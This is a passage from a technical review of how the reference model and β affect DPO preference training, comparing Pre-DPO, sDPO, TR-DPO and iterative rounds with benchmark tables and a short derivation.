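| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 6.1 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 18.6 | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
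| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

All eight policies scored higher than their guides, by 1.1 to 5.0 points. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with external references, all four policies scored below their references, and the best of them may only have imitated its reference. Imitation alone can't explain a policy that outscores the model it imitates, so the second training run must have added something.

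Three of the eight gains are each small enough to be chance, but the average gain of 2.5 points is much less likely to be. The gains have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so their average has a standard error of about 0.4. This standard error includes some of the variation between training runs as well as the judge's errors.

Tuning probably doesn't explain the average either. Pan and colleagues searched for the best β and learning rate in each round, so picking the best run should inflate the guide's score and the final model's score by similar amounts. The search does add work for a developer who copies the method, who has to tune two rounds instead of one.

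The results on Arena-Hard are similar. Seven of the eight scores rose, by 1.3 to 5.9 points. The exception was the Qwen base model with the DPO guide, whose score fell from 33.1 to 32.6, well within the benchmark's error. The average gain was 2.6 points. Answer length changed by less than 5% in every case, so longer answers don't explain the gains.

### Whether a stronger guide gives a better policy

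If a guide's strength matters, the better of two guides should produce the better policy. Each row of the table is a test of this, because the initial policy, data and second-round loss are the same and only the guide differs.

In three of the four settings, the stronger guide produced the better policy. On the Llama base model, the SimPO guide scored 2.6 points above the DPO guide, and the policy trained with it led by 5.6 points. On the Qwen base model, the SimPO guide led by 9.9 points and its policy by 9.8. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the DPO guide led by 2.5 points and its policy by 4.3, which rules out the explanation that SimPO always makes better guides.

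In the fourth setting, the instruction-tuned Qwen, the order was reversed, but the guides were only half a point apart. The two guides also scored nearly the same on Arena-Hard (62.9 for DPO and 62.4 for SimPO), but there the policy trained with the DPO guide did better, by 68.8 to 64.5. Such a split between benchmarks is roughly what one would expect from guides of equal strength.

These comparisons are the best evidence so far that a reference's strength affects the result, at least among references made from the policy itself. The effect can be large. The Qwen base model scored 24.8 with itself as the reference and 37.2 with the SimPO guide, using the same loss and preference pairs. But the guide itself scored 34.7, so a developer who had already trained it would gain only 2.5 points from the second run.

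A reference can be much stronger than the initial policy and still not help, as the instruction-tuned Llama shows. Its SimPO guide scored 33.8, against 19.0 for the initial policy, but training with that guide gave 35.0, slightly below the 36.3 from ordinary DPO. The 1.3-point deficit could be chance, but there is no sign that a guide almost 15 points stronger helped. In all the other cases, the guide was at least about as good as the model that ordinary DPO produced, and the result beat ordinary DPO. A better test of a candidate reference may therefore be whether it scores as high as a model trained with ordinary DPO would, which is a much stricter condition than scoring above the initial policy.

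### Extra training

Pre-DPO passes through the data twice, once to make the guide and once to train the final policy, so the gain could come from the extra training alone. To check, Pan and colleagues gave ordinary DPO a second pass, with the initial policy still as the reference.

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Llama-3.2-3B, base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pass | 10.5 | 36.3 |
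| DPO, two passes | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Pre-DPO with DPO guide | 12.5 | 39.3 |

A second pass of DPO helped neither model much. On the instruction-tuned model, Pre-DPO beat two passes by 4.1 points, which is convincing for a single comparison. The 1.5-point difference on the base model could be chance. Pan and colleagues say they tuned all their preference experiments, but they list the chosen settings only for the main runs. This makes it hard to judge how well they tuned the two-pass runs.

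This control does not test whether to keep training the guide with a frozen copy of itself as the reference, which is another natural use of the same computation. That run would have the same reference as Pre-DPO but would start from the guide instead of the initial policy, so comparing the two would show whether going back to the initial policy matters.

Pan and colleagues also found that the mean and median pair weights at the end of training were higher after Pre-DPO than after ordinary DPO, which they interpret as better use of the data. But a reference with higher margins raises the weights almost automatically. The weights could therefore have risen even if the policy's answers had not improved, so the win rates are better evidence of whether the answers improved.

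### Familiar and unfamiliar pairs

A guide's advantage might depend on having already seen the pairs it will be used on. Pan and colleagues tested this by splitting UltraFeedback at random into halves A and B. They trained one guide on each half, starting from an SFT version of Qwen2.5-3B, and then used each guide on both halves.

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Final training on half A | Final training on half B |
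|---|---|---|
| Initial policy as reference (DPO) | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Guide trained on half A | 13.9 | 13.8 |
| Guide trained on half B | 12.9 | 14.1 |

On each half, the guide trained on the same pairs gave the better result. On half A, that was the weaker guide (11.6, against 13.9 for the guide from half B). If only a guide's strength mattered, the guide from half B would have done better on both halves.

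Pan and colleagues conclude that guides work better on pairs they have already been trained on, because their information about how the policy can improve is then more accurate. The results fit this conclusion, but the differences of 1.0 and 0.3 points are small. Together they favour familiar pairs by 1.3 points, and if each score has an error of about 0.8 points, that total has an error of about 1.6. Familiarity may well matter in addition to strength, but this experiment is too small to establish it.

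It is also less favourable to Pre-DPO than the main results are. On half B, no guide improved on ordinary DPO by more than 0.2 points. On half A, the policy trained with the unfamiliar guide scored one point lower than the guide itself.

Pre-DPO deliberately uses a reference that has already been trained on the same preference pairs, which Kim and colleagues warned against. Kim and colleagues measured the margins of such a model but did not train a policy with it as the reference, so Pan and colleagues' scores are more direct evidence. Still, the references in Pre-DPO were trained for only one pass through the pairs, and a reference that had memorised the preference labels after many passes might do worse.

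### Two other laboratories

Liu and colleagues had run a small version of the same experiment a year earlier. They took their best DPO-trained Mistral model, which scored 16.24, and used it as the reference for training the original SFT model again. They tried five values of β; the best run scored 16.75, and the other four scored between 14.80 and 15.20, below the reference.

Liu and colleagues' best run beat the reference it used, which they present as further evidence for stronger references. But it gained only half a point, and its score was the highest of five. Pan and colleagues' larger average gain may come partly from their search over learning rates, or from references trained for less time. Liu and colleagues' recipe allowed up to three passes through UltraFeedback, which may have left less for a second run to learn.

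In their earlier run, an external Mistral reference was 4.3 points stronger than the repeated-DPO one and led to a policy 3.5 points better. But both policies scored within about half a point of their references, so neither experiment shows a clear improvement over the reference.

The other evidence comes from HyPO, a method by Yuan and colleagues that sets negative reference margins to zero. The full version uses a reference that has the same architecture as the policy and has already been trained with SimPO. This closely resembles Pre-DPO with a SimPO guide, except that HyPO also clips the negative margins and adds a fixed margin of 10 to every pair. Yuan and colleagues then removed one component at a time.

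| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | Base, length-controlled | Base, raw | Instruct, length-controlled | Instruct, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HyPO | 34.7 | 33.6 | 49.5 | 46.2 |
| Without the fixed margin | 33.2 | 32.5 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
| With the ordinary reference | 29.3 | 27.1 | 45.3 | 45.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | 40.9 | 41.3 |

Going back to the ordinary reference lowered scores by 4.1 points on average, nearly three times the drop from removing the fixed margin. Both length-controlled scores fell by more than chance would usually explain, although the raw score of the instruction-tuned model barely changed. SimPO scored 30.7 and 46.0 on the two models in the same study. If the reference was about as good as those SimPO models, the full method beat it by roughly 4 points on both models, though some of that gain comes from the other components.

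HyPO clips negative margins, so the better reference acted here mostly by adding weight to pairs it ranked correctly. It could do little to reduce the weight of pairs it ranked wrongly, though Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit of guides to both effects.

### Dividing the data into steps

Kim and colleagues proposed a different way to make a reference from the policy itself. Their method, stepwise DPO (sDPO), which appeared at the COLING conference in 2025, divides the preference data into parts and runs DPO on one part at a time. After each step, the trained model becomes both the reference and the starting point for the next step.

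The policy therefore never restarts from the initial model. Each step is ordinary self-reference DPO, starting from a better model than the previous step did. Unlike a guide in Pre-DPO, the reference has not yet been trained on the pairs used in that step.

Kim and colleagues trained an SFT version of Upstage's SOLAR 10.7B in two steps, first on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback. After the first step, the model's average margin on UltraFeedback had risen from −38.6 to −25.1, although it had not yet trained on that dataset. They describe the reference margin as a lower bound, since the DPO loss pushes the policy's margin above it on average, and argue that a higher bound leads to a better aligned model.

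| SOLAR 10.7B | Average of four benchmarks | TruthfulQA alone |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model before training | 69.51 | 58.80 |
| DPO on all the data at once | 72.67 | 67.90 |
| sDPO, OpenOrca first | 74.31 | 72.45 |
| sDPO, data split at random | 72.56 | 67.81 |

sDPO scored 1.6 points higher than DPO overall, but more than two-thirds of this gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. sDPO also raised the score on two benchmarks in which the model writes its own answers, from 61.0 to 68.8 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and from 7.35 to 7.43 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

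The last row of the table undermines the claim that the better reference caused the gain. With a random split, the policy still got a newly trained reference for its second step, but the gain over ordinary DPO disappeared. Most of sDPO's benefit therefore seems to come from the order of the data. Kim and colleagues measured how often the initial model ranked the pairs in each dataset correctly, and put the easier dataset first so that training would progress from easy pairs to hard ones.

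A better reference might still help when the data come in the right order. Testing this would require training on OpenOrca and then UltraFeedback with the original SFT model as the reference throughout, and comparing the result with sDPO. Kim and colleagues don't report such a run. Their experiment also has only two datasets, so the effect of going from "easy to hard" can't be separated from the effects of other differences between OpenOrca and UltraFeedback, or of finishing with UltraFeedback alone.

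Kim and colleagues considered going back to the SFT model at the second step, as Pre-DPO does, but decided against it partly because the loss started much higher. The higher loss follows from the formula. The reference's average margin was 13.5 above the SFT model's, which with β at 0.1 gives a starting loss of about 1.6 instead of 0.69. They compared loss curves for the two options, not the benchmark scores of finished models. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that training can start with a high loss and still produce a good policy.

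### What changes along with strength

A guide scores higher on benchmarks than the usual reference, but it has also trained on the same preference pairs and has higher margins on them overall. The comparison between stronger and weaker guides suggests that strength matters, but DPO and SimPO guides also have different margins, and nobody has varied a guide's benchmark score while keeping everything else fixed.

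Two rounds of training may also loosen the constraint that keeps the model close to the initial policy. In the ideal theory, each round adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the margins of its reference model. The second round's reference is the guide trained in the first, so the final margins include this addition twice. A single run with a smaller β would have a similar effect. For the two base models, Pan and colleagues' best β for ordinary DPO was the smallest they tried, so an even smaller value might have matched some of Pre-DPO's gain. This is less plausible for the instruction-tuned models, because they had tried values below the best β and found them worse.

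Higher margins could also help by keeping the training signal strong on every pair, whichever pairs the guide favours. The fixed margin in HyPO is a weak test of this. With the ordinary reference, it raised the average win rate by only about 0.1 points, but an addition of 10 is small compared with the change in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the average margin on UltraFeedback rose by 123 over the two steps of training.

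A better test would shuffle the changes in the guide's margins. The experimenter would calculate how far the first run had moved each pair's margin, reassign these changes to pairs at random, and add them to the initial policy's margins. The second run's reference margins would have the same average increase but would no longer reflect which pairs the first run had learned. If the policy still beat the guide, a general push towards larger margins would explain most of the gain. If it only matched ordinary DPO, the gain would depend on which pairs the guide favours, and a developer would have a good reason to train a guide.

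## Experiments that renew the reference during training

Pre-DPO freezes its reference model before the final training run. Gorbatovski and colleagues instead update the reference during training so that it stays close to the policy. They call the method trust-region DPO (TR-DPO), after optimisation methods that search a limited region around the current solution and then move the region.

Training starts with self-reference. TR-DPO then renews the reference in one of two ways:

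- A soft update follows every training step. It averages the parameters of the two models, giving the policy a weight of α and the old reference a weight of 1 − α.
- A hard update happens every τ steps and replaces the reference with a copy of the current policy.

The policy continues training from its current state after each reference update, whereas Pre-DPO restarts it from the initial policy. Renewing the reference added only about 3% to 4% to DPO's training time. But the reference has to stay in memory throughout training, because it keeps changing and so its margins can't be computed in advance.

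### The argument for a moving reference

During DPO training, both responses in a pair usually lose probability, which shifts to responses outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues link this shift to over-optimisation, in which a policy gets worse as it moves further from its reference.

They suggest that a policy gets stuck in this pattern because the loss flattens. If $w$ is the weight of a pair, the curvature of the loss on that pair has two terms, one proportional to $w$ and the other to $w(1-w)$. With β at 0.05, $w$ falls from its starting value of 0.5 to 0.007 once the policy margin is 100 above the reference margin, and both terms almost vanish. A hard update makes the two margins equal again, which returns $w$ to 0.5 and restores the curvature. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) argues similarly that, for models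 that read images, a renewed reference keeps the difference between the margins moderate.

This hypothesis may explain why a drifting policy fails to recover, but it doesn't explain why the drift starts, because a flat loss has only a small gradient. A smaller β would also keep the weights closer to 0.5, as Gorbatovski and colleagues acknowledge. At a β of 0.01, the pair in this example would have a weight of 0.27.

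They illustrated the leak with a very small network that chooses among three actions at each step and can produce nine sequences. They first trained it on three sequences, then ran preference training on a single pair for 200 passes, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Under DPO, some probability moved to the seven sequences outside the pair. With soft updates (α = 0.6) or hard updates (τ = 8), those seven lost probability and the chosen sequence gained it. IPO behaved the same way. KTO, a related method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, showed no leak even with a fixed reference.

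The example shows that renewal can stop the leak, but not that the leak does harm, because the seven other sequences aren't defined as good or bad. Hard updates also reset the pair's weight about 25 times in 200 passes, so the network kept learning from a pair that ordinary DPO had nearly stopped learning from. That extra training alone might explain the result.

### Results on Llama and Mistral

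Gorbatovski and colleagues tested TR-DPO on Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback prompts. Yuan and colleagues later used it as a baseline for HyPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Tested by | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 18.2 | 27.3 (soft), 27.7 (hard) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Gorbatovski and colleagues | 40.3 | 43.5 (soft), 42.8 (hard) |
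| Llama-3-8B, base | Yuan and colleagues | 24.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Yuan and colleagues | 40.9 | 46.7 |
| Mistral-7B, base | Yuan and colleagues | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Yuan and colleagues | 35.1 | 36.5 |

The gain of more than nine points on the Llama base model is probably overstated. Gorbatovski and colleagues took their DPO scores from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper instead of training their own baselines. They also tried eight values of α and five of τ on the base model, and the table shows the settings that scored best for DPO on this same benchmark.

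Yuan and colleagues ran both methods with the same small search over β and the learning rate. TR-DPO competed with their own method, so they had no reason to favour it. Their DPO baseline on the Llama base model was six points higher, yet renewal still added 7.5 points. Renewal raised all four length-controlled scores, by an average of 4.3 points, and all four Arena-Hard scores. The gains on Mistral are small enough to be due to chance. Renewal brought DPO about level with SimPO on the two Llama models and left it roughly two points behind on the two Mistral ones.

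Length-controlled scores may miss some of what changed. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gorbatovski and colleagues found a gain of about nine points in raw win rate but only about three after correcting for length, which suggests that the answers got longer. On MixEval, a collection of mostly knowledge and reasoning tasks, the base model averaged 71.2 with DPO and 71.1 or 71.3 with renewal, so the improvement in conversation, as rated by an AI judge, did not carry over to these tasks.

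More frequent renewal worked better on the Llama base model, up to a point. One pass through UltraFeedback takes about 480 training steps. The score rose from 20.3 with a single hard update at step 256 to 27.7 with one every 32 steps, then slipped to 26.4 with one every 16. Soft updates showed a similar trend, from 17.2 at an α of 0.1 to 27.3 at 0.8. Training became unstable when α reached 0.9 or τ fell below 16. Because the trend was steady across many runs, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

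### Mixed results on Pythia

Results were less consistent for the older Pythia models. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained three sizes on human preferences about dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts, with β at 0.05, α at 0.6 and τ at 512. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO with DPO on 500 prompts. Each cell gives TR-DPO's win percentage, then DPO's, and the rest were ties.

| Pythia model | Dialogue, soft | Dialogue, hard | Summaries, soft | Summaries, hard |
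|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B | 42.4 to 32.4 | 39.8 to 36.8 | 46.4 to 41.8 | 47.4 to 42.0 |
| 6.9B | 35.0 to 40.6 | 39.6 to 37.4 | 40.0 to 47.8 | 49.4 to 41.0 |
| 12B | 40.0 to 36.0 | 39.4 to 34.2 | 43.8 to 45.0 | 42.0 to 45.6 |

TR-DPO did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, and its lead averaged two points over all twelve. With 500 prompts, chance is an unlikely explanation only for leads of more than about eight points. Only two leads are that large, and both favour TR-DPO.

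One of these two results is hard to attribute to renewal. The paper lists one pass through the data in batches of 128 pairs, which is about 573 steps for the summary data. Hard updates at a τ of 512 would then replace the reference only once, 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate had fallen to about an eighth of its peak. A change that late should make almost no difference, yet the 6.9-billion-parameter model led by 8.4 points. Either the actual settings differed from those listed, or much of the lead comes from ordinary variation between training runs.

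Updating the reference too often also hurt performance. In the dialogue task, the 2.8-billion-parameter model lost to DPO by 51.0% to 29.6% with hard updates every 64 steps, or about 19 in the run. On Llama, 14 updates in a run gave the best result. A developer therefore can't copy a good value of τ from one model to another, and a badly chosen value can give worse results than a fixed reference.

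### Quality at the same distance from the start

A renewed reference lets the policy move further from the SFT model. A smaller β does too, so a fair comparison has to test the two methods at the same distance from that model. To do this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several values of β, measured each policy's KL divergence from the original SFT model, and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness, coherence and harmlessness.

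Close to the SFT model, fixed and renewed references gave similar ratings. Further away, DPO's ratings began to fall while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that lowering β alone can't match the effect of renewing the reference. To support this, they compared a TR-DPO run at a β of 0.03 with a DPO run at 0.01 that ended at the same distance from the SFT model. The TR-DPO policy gave both the chosen and the rejected responses more probability than the DPO policy did, so less had moved to responses outside the data.

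This is the best evidence that renewal does more than loosen the tie to the starting model, but it comes from one small model, one task and 150 prompts chosen to provoke. DPO reached the larger distances only through a smaller β. More passes or a higher learning rate would also have taken it further and might have led to a better policy. TR-DPO can also collapse, as it began to repeat words at an α of 0.6 and a β of 0.01.

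### Whether the gain comes from a stronger reference

A renewed reference improves as training improves the policy, so TR-DPO uses a stronger reference than DPO. Renewal also brings the reference closer to the policy, and it lets the policy move further from the SFT model in total, because each stage of training adds to the last.

The pair weights give a reason to doubt that the reference's strength is the cause. A reference trained in advance gives some pairs more weight than others, but a hard update resets every pair's weight to 0.5, however good the policy is, so the new reference adds no information about which pairs deserve more weight.

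Soft updates take this further. On average the reference trails the policy by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps, which is a quarter of a step when α is 0.8. The two margins are then almost equal all the time, and every pair keeps a weight close to 0.5. In the limit, the gradient on each pair is simply

$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta m_\theta,$$

which doesn't contain the reference at all. The policy raises the margin on every pair with equal force and never finishes with any of them, which may be why training broke down at an α of 0.9.

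A comparison with IPO supports this reading. The IPO loss has a different shape from DPO's, but immediately after a renewal it also weights every pair equally. If renewal keeps both losses near that point, the two methods should become nearly identical and their scores should converge. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO scored 40.3 and IPO 35.6 with a fixed reference, but 43.5 and 43.6 with soft updates. On the base model, they scored 18.2 and 14.4 with a fixed reference, but 27.7 and 28.1 with hard updates.

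The result for an α of 0.1 doesn't fit. The reference trails by nine steps, about the same as the average for hard updates every 16 steps, yet this setting scored 17.2, no better than DPO, while the hard updates scored 26.4. Rounding is one possible cause. If the software stores the reference in 16-bit numbers, a tenth of a very small change may round to zero, so the reference would hardly move.

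Two further runs would help to separate the explanations:

1. Train with no reference and give every pair a constant weight of 0.5. If this matched TR-DPO, the reference's strength could not be the cause, because there would be no reference.
2. At each hard update, take the new reference from a second run that started from the same SFT model with a different random seed. It would be about as strong as the policy but would have somewhat different margins. If strength is what matters, this should work as well as copying the policy itself.

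Both need to be compared with ordinary DPO at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, over a range of β values and training lengths. Otherwise, an improvement from moving further from the SFT model could be mistaken for the effect of a better reference.

### Renewal between rounds of training

Many developers train in rounds, and so renew the reference without treating this as a special method. A typical case is *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain features inside other neural networks. As in sDPO, the model from the first round becomes the reference for the second, but here it also helps to produce new preference pairs. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) trains a model on one kind of preference after another, also using the model from each stage as the reference for the next, and describes this as how practical pipelines work. Its evaluations use one fixed reference,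 because implicit rewards measured against different references are not on the same scale.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar schedule, in which Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training. Each round brought new SFT data and new human preferences, and DPO trained only on the latest batches. If Meta followed the usual convention and took each round's SFT model as the reference, the reference changed from round to round. The checkpoints released with *Tulu 3* (2024), at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, come from a simpler sequence of one SFT stage, one DPO stage and a final stage of reinforcement learning, so there was no later DPO round in which to renew the reference.

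The quality of these models doesn't show whether renewing the reference helped. In Llama 3's six rounds, the preference data, the SFT data and the models that wrote the responses all changed, and annotators wrote harder prompts as the model improved. Measuring the effect of renewal would require a second series of rounds that followed the same procedure but kept the original reference. Few developers would pay for that at full scale, and using a frozen copy of the latest model as the reference is more convenient.

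Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) did make this comparison on a smaller model in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*. They trained Gemma-1.1-7B to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code over several turns. In each of three rounds, the model tried every problem in a new set many times, and the researchers paired one correct attempt at a problem with one incorrect attempt to form a preference pair. Their version of DPO ignores the code's output because the model didn't write it.

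| Gemma-1.1-7B, problems solved | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 77.5% | 46.1% |
| After round 1 | 81.5% | 49.1% |
| After round 2, renewed reference | 82.5% | 49.7% |
| After round 3, renewed reference | 83.9% | 51.2% |
| Iterative training, fixed SFT reference | 79.9% | 48.0% |

Renewing the reference scored 4.0 points higher than keeping it fixed on GSM8K and 3.2 points higher on MATH. Both differences are larger than the choice of test problems would usually produce, although each comes from a single series of runs. The scores count correct answers, so they don't depend on an AI judge's preferences. Both methods use the SFT model as the reference in the first round. The fixed-reference result is slightly below the score after that round, so later rounds with the old reference seem to have added nothing.

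Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the level of regularisation, which the choice of reference sets, rather than to a stronger reference. A fixed reference keeps the model close to the SFT model in every round, while a renewed one limits only how far it moves in each round, so the total change can grow. In their account, training with a fixed reference optimises reward with a KL penalty, and training with a renewed one optimises reward alone. They expect renewal to improve results on the task, at some risk to the model's other abilities. A fixed reference with a smaller β might therefore have closed part of the gap, and these scores don't rule that out.

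Mathematics also suits renewal especially well, because a program can check the final answer, so most of the labels are right. Where labels are less reliable, each new reference can inherit the last policy's mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that these errors may grow from round to round and make over-optimisation worse, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found that renewal reduced it within a single run. The errors could grow because of how DPO weights pairs. With a fixed reference, DPO learns less from a mislabelled pair as it fits the label. Renewal resets the pair's weight to 0.5, and the policy starts learning the mistake again.

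Some developers limit the risk by renewing the reference more cautiously. *RealDPO* (2025), a method for video generation, keeps 99.6% of the old reference at each update, equivalent to an α of 0.004. *ATLAS* (2026) changes the reference in phases and adds a gate that uses scored answers to the policy's own recent prompts. A direct test would reverse a known share of the labels, then repeat the comparison between fixed and renewed references. If the advantage of renewal disappears as that share rises, developers should renew the reference less often when their labels are less accurate.

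## How the best β depends on the reference

Updating the reference and lowering β both let the policy move further from the SFT model, so their effects partly overlap. A β that suits one reference can be wrong for another. If an experiment swaps references without retuning β, its results may reflect a poorly matched β more than the change of reference.

### When the reference is the initial policy

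The developers of Zephyr and Tülu 2 both set β to 0.1. Liu and colleagues tried smaller values on the SFT versions of these two models, with the initial policy as the reference. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores and, for Mistral, the share of held-out pairs that the policy and the implicit reward rank correctly.

| β | Mistral 7B, score | Tülu 2 7B, score | Mistral, policy's ranking | Mistral, implicit reward's ranking |
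|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% | – |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% | 71.8% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% | 74.4% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% | 75.1% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4% | 76.6% |

Mistral and Tülu both did best at a β well below 0.1. So did a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, whose score rose from 4.82 to 5.89 at a β of 0.02, though it degenerated at 0.001. But Mistral's best score is only 2.2 points above its score at 0.1, and Tülu's only 1.1 points above, and either difference could be due to chance. The drop in scores when β is too low is much clearer. It starts at a different β for each model, since the best β for Mistral left Tülu below its starting score.

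The ranking columns suggest why a smaller β helps at first. In the ideal theory, training adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the reference margin. If a pair has a reference margin of −30 and a reward gap of 1, a β of 0.1 raises the margin only to −20, so the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, while a β of 0.02 raises it to 20, so the policy ranks the pair correctly. The implicit reward ranks the pair correctly in both cases, because it measures only the change from the reference.

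Mistral's results follow this pattern. The implicit reward's accuracy hardly depends on β, so all five runs learned the labels about equally well. The policy's accuracy climbs from 49.5% to 70.4% as the additions outgrow the reference's own margins. Tülu's climbs from 46.2% to 68.0%. (Liu and colleagues describe the correlation between β and the policy's accuracy as positive, but their figures show accuracy rising as β falls.)

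The harm from a small β appears in individual tokens. Liu and colleagues measured how much training changed the average log-probability of each token in the vocabulary. Most tokens changed little, but a few changed a lot, and the number of large changes grew as β fell. A change of −10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely, yet it has little effect on DPO's loss, which uses only the total for the whole response. In a 300-token response, a change of −10 in the end-of-sequence token affects the total as much as a change of −0.033 in every token, even though the small changes would leave the model's behaviour almost the same and the large one would leave it nearly unable to end a response.

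### The best β also depends on the data

In the ideal theory, only the ratio of the reward to β matters, so pairs whose responses differ twice as much in reward need twice the β to produce the same policy.

*β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern with Pythia models trained on about 170,000 human-labelled dialogues from Anthropic. The two responses to a prompt in this dataset are often close in quality. Wu and colleagues made a second version with a wider gap by replacing each rejected response with one written by an SFT version of Pythia-2.8B. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with the wider gap, raising β increased the model's win rate.

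The replacement changed the quality gap, and it must also have lowered the reference margins, because a Pythia reference probably gives high probability to text that another Pythia model wrote. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Under self-reference, their best β was 0.005 for both base models, 0.01 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.05 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The base models needed a smaller β even though they trained on answers from many different systems, which probably varied more in quality than the answers the instruction-tuned models wrote themselves. A weak reference would explain this, since a policy gains little by staying close to a weak model. But here too, the data changed along with the reference.

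### Other references

Liu and colleagues repeated the sweep with their two external references, over a wider range of β.

| Initial policy and reference | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 18.74 | 20.25 | 19.58 | 17.18 | 15.34 |
| Mistral 7B with Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 13.29 | 9.59 | 10.99 | 15.37 | 11.70 |
| Tülu 2 7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7.61 | 7.85 | degenerate | degenerate | degenerate |
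| Tülu 2 7B with Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 9.79 | 11.17 | 10.31 | 9.16 | 3.29 |

With the better external reference for each policy, the best β was 1, which is 100 times the best self-reference value for Mistral and 50 times the best for Tülu. Mistral's scores at 10, 1 and 0.1 were within 1.5 points of one another, so any β in that range may work about equally well. The increase over the self-reference value is more certain than the exact figure, because lowering β to 0.01 reduced Mistral's score by 3.1 points.

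Liu and colleagues conclude that the best β is larger with a stronger, suitable reference. Strength alone was not enough when Mistral trained with the Llama 3 reference, as the best β was still 0.01 and raising it to 1 lowered the score by 5.8 points. A large β pulls the policy's margins towards the reference's, which helps only if those margins are worth copying. Since Liu and colleagues judge suitability by the final scores, a developer can't use their finding to decide in advance whether to raise or lower β.

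Pan and colleagues' guides are safer candidates because each is a trained copy of the initial policy. The best β rose in seven of their eight runs and stayed the same in the other.

| Initial policy | Best β, itself as reference | Best β, DPO guide | Best β, SimPO guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
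| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The β values come from a coarse grid with nothing between 0.01 and 0.05. The learning rate was also higher than in ordinary DPO in five of the eight runs. A higher learning rate moves the policy further from the reference, which a larger β limits, so part of the increase in β may offset the faster training. Still, β increased in seven runs and decreased in none, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

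### Two rounds of training as one

A short derivation explains why a guide calls for a larger β. Let $\pi_0$ be the initial policy, and suppose the first round reaches the ideal optimum for a reward $r$ at a coefficient $\beta_1$:

$$\pi_1(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta_1}.$$

The second round uses $\pi_1$ as the reference, with the same reward and a coefficient $\beta_2$. Its optimum is

$$\pi_2(y) \propto \pi_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta_2} \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)\left(1/\beta_1 + 1/\beta_2\right)}.$$

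This is also the optimum of a single round with $\pi_0$ as the reference and a combined β given by

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta_1} + \frac{1}{\beta_2}.$$

Two successive rounds of DPO have the same effect as a single round with a β smaller than either of theirs. For a pair with a reward gap of 1 and an initial margin of −150, a first round with β = 0.01 adds 100 to the margin, bringing it to −50. A second round with β = 0.01 adds another 100, bringing it to 50, the same margin that a single round with β = 0.005 would produce. If the second round used β = 1 instead, it would add only 1.

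Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, show that in the special case where every round uses the same β and the reference is renewed, $K$ rounds are equivalent to one round at $\beta/K$. They study rewards that a program can check, such as those for correct answers in mathematics, but the algebra is the same.

The rule accounts for the larger β in the second round. If the first round already used the best β for the initial policy, the policy has moved as far as it usefully can, so $\beta_2$ should be very large to keep further change small. The same reasoning predicts that the second round won't improve on the guide at all. If the first round used a β larger than the best value, the second round can still improve the policy. For example, with a best β of 0.01 and a guide trained at 0.1, the second round should use about 0.011.

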